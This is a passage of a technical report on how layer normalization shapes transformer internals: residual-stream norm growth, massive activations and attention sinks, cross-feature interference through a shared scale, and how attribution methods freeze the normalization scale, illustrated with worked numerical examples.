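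The derivative describes small changes. A larger perpendicular write, of length a, turns a stream of length L by arctan(a/L), so a write as long as the stream turns it by 45 degrees. A radial write leaves the normalized vector unchanged unless it points against the stream and is longer than the stream, in which case the normalized vector flips to the opposite point on the sphere.

No component can read information stored only in the length of the current stream, but a later write can turn a difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose the streams of two tokens are (3, 0) and (30, 0). An MLP receives the same normalized vector for both and writes the same output, say (0, 3). This turns the first stream by 45 degrees and the second by about 6, so the next component receives different normalized vectors. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes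 pre-norm as an "implicit inhibitor" because a layer can write a sizeable vector to a long stream and still barely change its direction. Its architecture keeps the length in a separate stream, so that each layer's contribution no longer depends on the length.

The length of a component's write therefore indicates little about its importance in a circuit unless one compares it with the length of the residual stream at the point where another component reads from it.

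### Why the stream grows with depth

In most pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, an ordinary token's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, increasing nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. If layer 5 adds a vector to the stream and later layers leave it unchanged, that vector therefore has about a fifth of its original weight after normalization at layer 41. In some models, the norm falls over part of the network.

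The residual stream would grow somewhat even if every component wrote vectors of the same length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues this from the fact that independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. The sum of L writes of length 1 then has a length of about √L. The next write would have to be about √L long to have as much influence as everything before it. Later components therefore need to write longer vectors to keep the same influence, which makes the stream grow even faster. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) calls this the "PreNorm dilution problem".

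Growth of 4.5% per layer compounds, so in a deep network it is steeper than the √L pattern. Each layer would have to add a vector about 30% as long as the residual stream if that vector were perpendicular to the stream, or a shorter one if it pointed partly along the stream.

Another likely reason for growth is that adding to the stream is easier than deleting from it. A component can overshadow an earlier write c by writing anything larger, but to delete c it has to write exactly −c. It reads only c divided by the normalization scale, so it can't compute the right size unless that scale is predictable.

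The normalized input always has the same length, so later components must produce longer outputs from it. They can do this through larger weights or a larger share of active neurons, and the latter accounts for part of the growth in GPT-2 XL's MLPs. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the normalization gains are the likely source, since training penalizes large values in the weight matrices. *LayerRoPE* found that the gains in its 16 pretrained models grow from layer to layer and also rotate, with about 99% of coordinates following a single trajectory. It interprets this as a code for each layer's depth and questions the usual view that growth is a defect. Its own models, which receive depth explicitly, reached the lowest loss at every size tested, even though the variance of their residual stream rose to between 4 and 100 times that of the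 models they were based on.

Later writes don't always grow in proportion to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each component's write relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network, and later layers, except the last few, mostly change the stream much less than earlier ones do.

The position of the normalization affects how large the residual stream can grow. For pre-norm models trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Kan and colleagues proved an upper bound that rises exponentially with the number of layers. For peri-norm models, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the bound rises only linearly, because each component's output lies on an ellipsoid of fixed size and can add only a limited amount to the stream. A trained model may stay far below either bound.

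Some recent designs replace the plain sum to avoid dilution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the Kimi team's Attention Residuals, which apply attention across depth, with softmax weights over the outputs of earlier layers. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks and combines at most 9 sources, including the embedding, each time it attends across depth. The running sum from the start of this report doesn't describe such a model, so an analyst would have to record the depth weights on each prompt, much as with ordinary attention weights, before splitting the stream into contributions.

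### The first token's enormous vector

At a given layer, the normalization scale varies little among ordinary tokens. Heimersheim noted that it is much larger for the first token of a text and for end-of-text markers, and computed a separate average scale for these cases in GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues measured the difference in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. The length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 at the attention step of layer 3, and the vector ends up close to ten times as long as those of other tokens. This difference disappears in the versions they retrained without normalization.

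GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 coordinates, so √d is 32. By the derivative above, a perpendicular write of length 10 moves a normalized vector by 0.64 if the stream's length is 500, but only 0.09 if it is 3,600. Once the first token's vector has grown, ordinary writes barely change what later components read from it.

Other models show even larger jumps. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, ran 7,500 maths problems through six models, including Pythia 410M, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The length of the first token's vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers and, in each model, at the same layer for every prompt. Most of the length comes from a few coordinates with extreme values, which researchers call massive activations.

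These vectors tend to appear with attention sinks, where many heads attend heavily to the first token even when it carries no useful information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and changes in the share of heads with a sink. The correlation varied considerably among models.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how normalization connects the two in the Llama and Qwen families:

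1. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write extreme values into a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP's output in these coordinates is roughly a large constant times the square of how well its input matches one particular direction.
2. The first token reliably matches this direction, because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced a massive activation when placed first.
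3. The extreme values stay in the stream through the middle layers, since later writes to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
4. Normalization divides the whole vector by its now enormous scale. The few extreme coordinates remain large, and the rest shrink almost to zero.
5. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write the opposite values and cancel the spike.

Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 2,000 and the rest have size 1. The vector's root mean square is about 31. Dividing by it makes the large coordinate 64 and the others about 0.03, so nearly everything specific to the token is gone. The extreme coordinates keep almost the same ratios across texts, so very different first tokens land at nearly the same point on the sphere. In Llama 2 7B, the cosines between these first-token vectors are close to 1.

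The key that a head computes from the first token is then also nearly constant. Training can adjust the head's queries to match this key, which gives the head a default place to attend. Sun and colleagues describe the constant vector as an implicit parameter of the model. An analyst should likewise treat it as closer to a bias than to information about the first word.

The constancy also makes the last step possible. At the first token, the values needed to cancel an earlier write are almost the same every time, so the weights can store them. At most other tokens, a component cannot reliably compute the exact size of the write it would need.

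### Whether attention sinks need massive activations

In a trained pre-norm model, attention sinks can depend on the massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the first MLP's output at the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length. The share of heads with a sink fell to zero, from between 85% and 100%.

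Models trained under other conditions find different ways to form sinks. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and changed only the normalization. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
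| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Input and output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output of each block, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others. Attention sinks remained in every version, while the massive activations became much smaller. Pre-norm models use massive activations to form sinks, but transformers in general can form sinks without them.

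### Why training produces such long vectors

In a pre-norm model, a vector's length has little effect on the forward pass but matters in training, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. Gradients pass backwards through the transpose of J, so they too are inversely proportional to the vector's length.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that the first token's vector grows because a longer vector weakens the gradient before it re-enters the residual stream. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients also flow back to it. In most of the models examined, the gradient there was 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

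They tested the idea by reducing gradients another way. In one version of a 300-million-parameter model, they left the forward computation unchanged and shrank only the gradients that pass through the attention values. After training, this model still had many attention sinks, but its first-token vectors were much shorter. This is good evidence for the explanation, since a purely forward account doesn't explain why the vectors would shrink. But they ran this control at only one small model size and don't rule out other causes, such as the optimizer or numerical precision.

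In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a few fixed coordinates are unusually large at almost every token, not only the first. In models that depend on these coordinates, the normalization gains for them are tiny, as low as 0.006 where the average is about 1, so the components that read the normalized vector receive little from them directly. Qiu and colleagues propose that the main effect of these coordinates in the forward pass is to increase the scale that normalization divides by, which shrinks every other coordinate.

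If a vector has one coordinate of 100 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1, the large coordinate raises the scale from 1 to about 1.86, which shrinks the others to 0.54. If its gain is 0.006, the large coordinate comes out as only 0.32. An analyst looking at the raw stream would overrate this coordinate as a source of information, while one looking only at the folded weights might dismiss it.

Several training runs of 2-billion-parameter models support this account:

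- Capping the stream's activations at 100 or less made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970.
- In models with a learned gate in the attention layers, training survived a cap of 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960.
- Adding a gate after RMSNorm to such a model, so that it could rescale vectors directly, reduced the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430. The loss improved slightly, to 1.951.

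The last result is the most informative because the large values shrank without a cap once the model had another way to rescale. But the differences in loss are small, so the large values seem to matter more for stable training than for the quality of the finished model.

DynamicTanh matched normalization in the 7-billion-parameter experiment, but in Qiu and colleagues' standard model it converged only at the lowest learning rate they tried, with a loss of 2.216 against 1.964 for the normalized baseline. A likely reason is that their baseline used a learning rate about 14 times that of the 7-billion-parameter runs, and normalization may be much harder to replace at high learning rates.

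Some large models no longer have massive activations at the first token. Qiu and colleagues found values above 1,000 in Qwen3-235B, but a maximum of only 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. They found none in GPT-OSS, whose attention heads have a learned sink that isn't a real token. In all of these models, a few coordinates are still unusually large at most tokens, so they continue to influence the scale by which normalization divides the others.

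## How a shared scale makes independent features interfere

Suppose a model stores two features in orthogonal subspaces, so that a matrix can read one without the other. After normalization, the matrix receives that feature divided by a scale that depends on both. A change in one feature therefore changes how strongly every component reads the other.

### A worked example

In this example, the residual stream has four coordinates. The first two store whether a noun is plural, and the last two store its topic. One head attends to plural nouns, and its query and key matrices have zeros for the topic coordinates. The text contains "dogs", with the vector (3, 0, 0, t), and "sheep", which can be singular or plural, with the vector (2, 0, 0, 1.5). The head's attention score is twice the first coordinate it receives.

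Without normalization, "dogs" scores 6 and "sheep" scores 4, whatever the topic. With RMSNorm, "sheep" scores 3.2, and the score for "dogs" depends on the topic strength t:

| Topic strength t | Root mean square | Plural value received | Score for "dogs" | Attention to "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 69% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 31% |
| 8 | 4.27 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 14% |

The plural signal in "dogs" is 3 in every row, yet a strong topic makes the head attend more to "sheep" than to "dogs". Sharpening the head's attention by making the query ten times as long wouldn't fix this. Attention to "dogs" would still fall from 99.97% to 0.03% as t rises from 0 to 4.

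The effect on an attention head depends on which token's scale changes. A larger scale at the attending token shrinks all of its attention scores by the same factor, which spreads attention more evenly but keeps the scores in the same order. The scales at the tokens it attends to can change separately, which can reorder the scores. These scales also shrink or enlarge the values that the head moves.

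### The condition for no interference

In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) asked when a pre-norm model can avoid this interference. They started from known circuits, where some heads need only one kind of information. A head that attends to the previous token, for example, needs only positions. They use the term "semantic subspace" for the part of the residual stream that such a head reads.

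If x_A and x_B are the parts of the vector that store features A and B, the squared length is

|x|² = |x_A|² + |x_B|² + 2 x_A · x_B

A head that reads feature A is unaffected by feature B only if the total length doesn't depend on B, and the same applies with A and B swapped. Menary and colleagues conclude that each feature must have a fixed length and that the dot product of the two must be constant. That constant has to be zero, because otherwise the value of A would restrict the possible values of B. They call this structure orthogonal spheres.

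In the example, the topic vector would always need length 4 and could vary only in direction, as in (4, 0), (0, 4) or (−4, 0). A yes-or-no feature would have to be +4 or −4, not 4 or 0. This condition removes one degree of freedom from each subspace. It also conflicts with how interpretability researchers usually describe features, as directions that are absent from most tokens and vary in strength when present.

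The condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary, despite the theorem. The proof assumes that changes in the terms can't cancel, but a third part of the vector could change to keep the total constant. With a plural strength of 3 and a topic strength of 4, a filler coordinate of 12 gives a total length of 13. If the topic strength drops to 0, raising the filler to about 12.65 restores that length. It is unknown whether trained models do anything like this.

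### Circuit collapse

Attention is sparse when a head puts almost all its weight on one token. Small changes in the lengths of queries and keys then barely affect the attention weights, because the leading token's score is far ahead of the others. But if the changes are large enough to give another token the highest score, the head abruptly switches to that token. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse, because any later step that relies on the head now receives information from the wrong token.

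Suppose the leading token has score w₁ and a competitor has a positive score w₂. If their keys change in length by fractions κ₁ and κ₂, the head switches when

w₁/w₂ < (1 + κ₂)/(1 + κ₁)

A 10% lead in attention score disappears when the competitor's key grows by more than 10% relative to the leader's. Larger query weights don't prevent this, because they multiply both scores and leave the ratio unchanged. Overtaking requires a larger relative change when the keys point in clearly different directions. If the keys start at equal length and the leader's is aligned with the query, a competitor 10 degrees away overtakes after a relative change of 1.5%, and one 30 degrees away after 15%. A competitor with a zero or negative score can never overtake a positive one this way, because rescaling doesn't change signs.

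### The experiment on addition

To estimate how fragile real heads are, Menary and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer to add and subtract two- or three-digit integers, then multiplied the lengths of its queries, keys and values by random factors.

With each layer disturbed separately, 1% of sparse attention patterns switched to another token at a noise level of 11%. Two other models, one of them larger and trained on harder sums, reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5%. Counting only switches after which attention was still sparse raised the original model's level to 17%.

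Noise of only 1% in all layers at once cut accuracy by 10% or more. Most of the damage came from heads with spread-out attention, while sparse heads tolerated noise of a few percent. This matches the theory, but heads with spread-out attention may simply be more common or more important in this model.

Menary and colleagues also measured the variation in length among the vectors each head attends to. In the main model, 90% of the lengths were within 20% of the median, and in the other two models, 90% were within about 30%. Noise of 11% is therefore no larger than the natural variation. But the model learned its weights with that variation present, and the experiment added random noise on top. The experiment also drew separate noise factors for queries, keys and values, whereas pre-norm divides all three by the same scale at a given token. The collapse rates measure how much noise the heads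 tolerate, not how often features interfere with each other in normal use. Menary and colleagues state that they did not observe interference directly.

### Normalizing queries, keys and values instead

A head could apply its matrices first and normalize afterwards, a design called QKV-Norm. The query matrix picks out the plural coordinates and the model divides by the length of the result, so the topic doesn't affect the scale. Features then only need to be linearly independent, as in a model without normalization. However, normalizing the result removes information about how strong the head's own feature is and keeps only its direction.

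On the addition task, QKV-Norm performed about as well as pre-norm on familiar sums but worse on unfamiliar ones:

| Numbers per sum | Pre-norm accuracy | QKV-Norm accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 6, as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 7 to 9 | 66.7% | 46.8% |

If interference were the main obstacle to generalization, QKV-Norm should have done better on the unfamiliar sums. The pre-norm model also often used sparse attention, which the QKV-Norm model rarely did. The comparison uses only one training run per design, so chance may explain part of the gap.

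In language models, the results for QKV-Norm are better. In *HybridNorm*, Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 550 million parameters on 400 billion tokens. Replacing pre-norm with QKV-Norm in the attention layers lowered perplexity on web text from 20.30 to 19.96. Keeping pre-norm and also normalizing queries and keys gave 20.22. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gain to more stable gradients and did not test for interference.

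Qwen3 and other models that normalize queries and keys already have part of this protection. Since the shared scale cancels out of their attention scores, it shouldn't cause circuit collapse.

### Why many features may average out

The "dogs" example exaggerates the problem because its vector contains only two features. Suppose a stream has many orthogonal features of equal strength, each active rarely and independently, with an average of m active at once. The squared length is proportional to the number of active features, which typically varies by √m. The length then varies by about 1/(2√m) of its mean, which is 25% for 4 active features, 5% for 100 and 2.5% for 400.

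A large constant coordinate further reduces how much the scale varies. If the vector for "dogs" had an extra coordinate fixed at 12, adding a topic of strength 4 would raise the vector's length from 12.4 to 13 and cut the attention score by 5% instead of 40%. Massive activations could have this effect where they stay nearly the same across texts.

Averaging works less well when features tend to appear together or when one is very strong. If a single feature accounts for 20% of the squared length, losing it makes every other feature 12% stronger after normalization.

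Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the total variation in the stream's length in seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The standard deviation was only 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean, and this ratio shrank roughly as 1/√d in wider models, as the averaging argument predicts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it was 3.2%, about what the formula above gives for 240 active features.

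These figures probably understate the variation that matters for circuit collapse, which depends on differences between tokens within one text. Guda measured only the last token of each of 40 prompts that asked for one-word answers, so the vectors came from similar positions in similar texts.

### Evidence from larger models and feature dictionaries

No published study appears to have measured this interference directly in a large language model or in a sparse feature dictionary, though work from 2026 has tested related effects. A direct test would compute the scale each token would have without an unrelated feature, recompute a head's attention scores using those scales, and count how often the most attended token changes.

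*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the grammatical links between words from the stream before and after normalization. The best probe found 77.6% of the links in the raw stream and 77.4% in the normalized stream. Differences in scale between tokens evidently did little to obscure syntax, except at the deepest layers, where the gap was larger. Since the probes were fitted separately to each version, the result is weaker evidence about how these differences affect a head whose weights are fixed.

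Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, rescaled whole vectors in the middle layers of Pythia-410M by roughly 20% to 30%. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotations that moved the vectors equally far left it at 87.9%. The rotations did more damage to general next-token prediction, but in a small RMSNorm model that pattern reversed. The next normalization removes any rescaling of the whole vector, so the damage must come from a changed balance between the existing stream and what is later added to it, which is a different effect from one feature changing the strength of another.

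When a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary of features described earlier, reconstructs one feature with the wrong strength, the shared scale can spread the error to the other features. Suppose it reconstructs "dogs" with the correct plural strength of 3 but a topic strength of 3 instead of 4. The vector's length falls from 5 to 4.24, so after normalization the next component receives a plural signal that is 18% too strong. If both strengths had been too low by the same percentage, normalization would have removed the error.

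Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active features low by penalizing their total strength, often understate those strengths. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept such a dictionary's selected features and refitted their strengths, which rose by nearly a quarter on average. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already found reconstructions that were too short and presented a design that largely corrects them. However, an average doesn't show how uneven the errors are across features, and only uneven errors change what the next component receives.

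Reconstructions can also be far too long. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained a standard dictionary on Qwen3-8B. For the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. In a separate test without a dictionary, swapping the directions of two tokens' vectors changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. This suggests that an error in overall length alone does limited harm, but it doesn't show what happens when the strength of a single feature is wrong.

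*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalized overlap between dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B so that researchers could change one feature without disturbing others. Making features more nearly orthogonal reduces the interference from overlapping directions, but even perfectly orthogonal features share a normalization scale, so removing one still strengthens the rest.

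## Linearizing a transformer by freezing the normalization scale

Most circuit analyses avoid the problem of the shared scale by treating it as a known number. Researchers call this "freezing" the scale, but use the word for two different procedures.

To freeze the scale, the analyst runs the model on one prompt, records the number that each normalization divides by at each token, and holds these numbers fixed. Using them reproduces the run exactly, so errors arise only when the analyst asks how the output would differ if part of the run changed. A constant scale, by contrast, is a single average over many tokens, used for every input. Hardly any token has exactly the average scale, so using it changes the model's output even when nothing else changes.

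Heimersheim found that replacing the scales in all of GPT-2 Small's normalizations with constants at once breaks the model. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token, either stopped being a valid number or stayed far above 20. The original model's loss on web text is about 3.1, and guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Replacing the scales gradually while retraining the model works, as a later section describes.

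The failure probably comes from compounding errors. If a token's stream is 20% too long, a working normalization still gives the next component an input of the usual length, but a constant scale gives it one that is 20% too large. The component then tends to write a larger output, which lengthens the stream further. This can happen at each of GPT-2 Small's 24 successive components.

None of this counts against the frozen scale, which leaves the output of the original run unchanged.

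### The expansion, step by step

With a frozen scale, the analyst can split the output into contributions as follows:

1. Fold the gain, bias and centring into the neighbouring weights.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record every component's write, the attention weights and the scale at each normalization.
3. Treat each division as multiplication by a known number, 1/σ.
4. Multiply out the sums, so that each component gets its own term.
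5. Add up the terms and compare the total with the model's actual output.

Take a model with four coordinates, one attention head and an MLP with a single neuron. On some prompt, the embedding is (1, 1, −1, −1), which has a scale of 1. The head writes (1, −3, 3, −1), which makes the stream (2, −2, 2, −2), with a scale of 2. The MLP then writes (3, −1, −3, 1), and the final stream is (5, −3, −1, −1), with a scale of 3. If a token's row of the unembedding is (1, −2, 1, 1), its logit splits up like this:

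| Component | Dot product with the unembedding row | Divided by the final scale |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −3 | −1 |
| Head | 9 | 3 |
| MLP | 3 | 1 |
| Final stream | 9 | 3 |

The three contributions add up to the logit, 3. The MLP's contribution of 1 can be split further. Suppose its neuron reads the third coordinate of the normalized stream and passes on positive inputs unchanged. Its input is 2/2 = 1, with −1/2 = −0.5 from the embedding and 3/2 = 1.5 from the head, so the MLP's contribution to the logit splits the same way. Through the direct path and the MLP together, the head contributes 4.5 and the embedding −1.5, which still add up to 3.

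Step 5 catches bookkeeping mistakes such as a forgotten bias or an unfolded gain, but it doesn't test whether the contributions predict what happens when something changes. In the example, subtracting the MLP's contribution from the logit of 3 leaves 2. But if the analyst removes the MLP's write from the final stream and recomputes the scale, the scale falls from 3 to 2 and the logit stays at 6/2 = 3. The next section covers the size of such errors in real models.

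### Direct logit attribution and circuit studies

The simplest use of the frozen scale is direct logit attribution, the calculation in the table above. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) give the formula for a model with unfolded weights. They subtract the vocabulary's average row from the token's row of the unembedding, multiply by the gain, divide by the recorded standard deviation, and take the dot product with each component's write. To compare two candidate answers, they use the difference between the two tokens' rows instead.

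At a single token, the final scale divides every direct contribution by the same number, so it can't change their order or their shares of the total. The scale matters when an analyst averages contributions over many prompts or compares paths that pass through different normalizations. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes reading a component's output by projecting it directly through the unembedding. Leaving out the scale this way preserves the ranking at one token, but leaving out a gain that hasn't been folded into the unembedding can change it.

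The same split works at any normalization. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) applies it to the first attention layer, where the stream is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. It centres both embeddings and divides each by the standard deviation of their sum, which gives one term each for the token, position and bias. The paper calls this approximate because both embeddings affect the divisor, and it leaves deeper layers for future work. On a given input, however, the terms add up exactly, and the division in deeper layers needs no further approximation once the scale there is recorded.

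An analysis of weights alone has no normalization scale to record, because it doesn't run the model on any text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) computes how strongly components are connected from folded and centred weights in this way, so its map leaves out the division by the scale.

Heimersheim lists several circuit studies that hold the scale fixed. McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied copy suppression, in which an attention head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of a word from earlier in the text that the model is about to repeat. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a one-layer transformer's MLP. In both cases, fixing the final scale makes the direct effect on the logits linear, so doubling what the head or feature writes doubles its contribution. Heimersheim describes these studies as replacing the scale with a constant average.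 However, the GPT-2 Small failure doesn't apply to them, because measuring a contribution with a fixed scale does not require running the model with one.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to chains of features in GPT-2 Small. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. With the attention weights fixed as well, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features, and the attributions of the starting points add up to the final feature's activation.

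A single contribution to a feature's activation can exceed the total activation. Ge and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside square brackets, in text such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]". At the 3, an earlier feature for opening brackets contributed 314% of this feature's activation. Negative contributions, mostly from a closing-bracket feature, cancelled the excess.

They also stress that the weight connecting two features is the same for every input, which makes a circuit found on one prompt more likely to apply to others. If there is a normalization between the features, the weight is the same only before dividing by the token's scale.

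### Relevance propagation treats the denominator as constant

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes an output score backwards through the network, giving each input token a share. The shares should add up to the score. A simple way to compute them is to multiply each input by its gradient, and for a linear function these products add up to the score exactly.

Gradient-times-input attribution fails for normalization. The derivative of normalization is zero along the stream's own direction, so multiplying the gradient by the whole stream always gives zero. In the example above, the attributions are −1.33 for the embedding, 2 for the head and −0.67 for the MLP, which add up to 0 although the logit is 3.

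The usual remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant when computing gradients, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed for transformers in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). This restores the shares of −1, 3 and 1. With folded weights, if coordinate i of the normalized vector has relevance Rᵢ, coordinate i of the stream receives the same Rᵢ, because dividing by a constant does not change relevance. A component that wrote cᵢ to a stream coordinate with value xᵢ receives the share Rᵢcᵢ/xᵢ.

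The methods differ more in how they treat attention. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax and through the product of queries and keys, while its variant CP-LRP holds the attention pattern fixed. Chen and colleagues compared both with their own method, UNPACK, which divides credit among a head's queries, keys and values. They removed tokens from 300 sentences, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the resulting probabilities of GPT-2 Small's prediction. The gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP, 0.049 for CP-LRP and about zero for a random order. The methods differ in several ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the normalization rule.

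### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the best-known method that relies on frozen scales. Its attribution graphs show how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a smaller 18-layer research model, produces a particular next token. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a graph traces how features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to the completion "DAG".

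The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. In the 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong, and fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The resulting "local replacement model" matches all of the original's activations and logits on that prompt.

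The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ d_ℓᵀ J_ℓ r_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and r_t is the vector t uses to read from the stream. J_ℓ is the matrix of derivatives that connects layer ℓ to t, with a "stop-gradient" on MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators, which means the software treats them as constants when it computes derivatives. The MLP outputs need a stop-gradient because the transcoder's features already represent the routes through the MLPs.

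The remaining routes run along the residual stream or through attention heads. Each step through a head multiplies the signal by the head's attention weight and W_OV matrix, and divides it by the normalization scale recorded at the token the head reads from. Every route between two features is then linear, so a feature's input, before its activation function, equals the sum of its incoming edges.

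In the earlier example, if a transcoder feature replaced the neuron, its input of 1 would still be the sum of −0.5 directly from the embedding and 1.5 through the head. Heads aren't nodes in these graphs, so if the head read only from that token, the two parts would form a single edge of weight 1 from the embedding.

The graph has no edge for a feature's influence on a normalization denominator, so a feature that affects the output only by increasing the residual stream's norm appears unconnected to it. The graph also omits features' influence on attention patterns, which Ameisen and colleagues treat as a major limitation. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph links this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why any head attended there.

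A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to attention scores. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for each pair of features at the two tokens, plus bias and error terms. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys, each feature vector first passes through a linearized version of that normalization. The decomposition therefore takes the normalization scales at both tokens as given and doesn't explain how they arise.

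Normalization affects the shape of the graphs. Because the residual stream of the 18-layer model grows with depth, the model has to write the same information repeatedly to keep it strong after normalization. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain as one feature that writes to many layers. On a similar prompt about capitals, using a cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path from 3.7 to 2.3 steps. The resulting graph is easier to read but hides any real computation within the chain.

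### One matrix for each token

If the analyst freezes everything nonlinear, no features are needed and the whole model reduces to a set of matrices. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. RMSNorm becomes x/RMS(x*), where x* is the actual input and counts as a constant when the software computes derivatives. Golden also fixes the softmax output in attention and the nonlinear factor in each MLP. The final vector y is then

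y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

with one matrix for each token embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ at higher numerical precision, so the remaining error is only rounding.

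Arcadia Science (2025) explains that before researchers used this idea on language models, they applied it to networks with ReLU activations and no biases, where the ordinary derivatives already reproduce the output. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so the same matrix also works for nearby inputs. Golden notes that a transformer's matrices, by contrast, reproduce the output only at the exact input they came from and can be very different a short distance away.

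The matrices still contain recognizable information. A few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and many of the leading ones correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". Golden also applied a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" to other prompts, and Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". This pilot test used only a few examples, but it suggests that the matrices carry some meaning beyond the prompt that produced them.

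Reproducing the output is weak evidence for an explanation, however, because for any function and any single input, some matrix gives the same output. For a function f and input x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/|x|² maps x to f(x) but contains no information about how f works. Ge and colleagues similarly warn that writing a layer as W(x)x and treating W(x) as constant is trivial unless the analyst also explains how the parts of x affect W(x) or shows that W(x) hardly varies.

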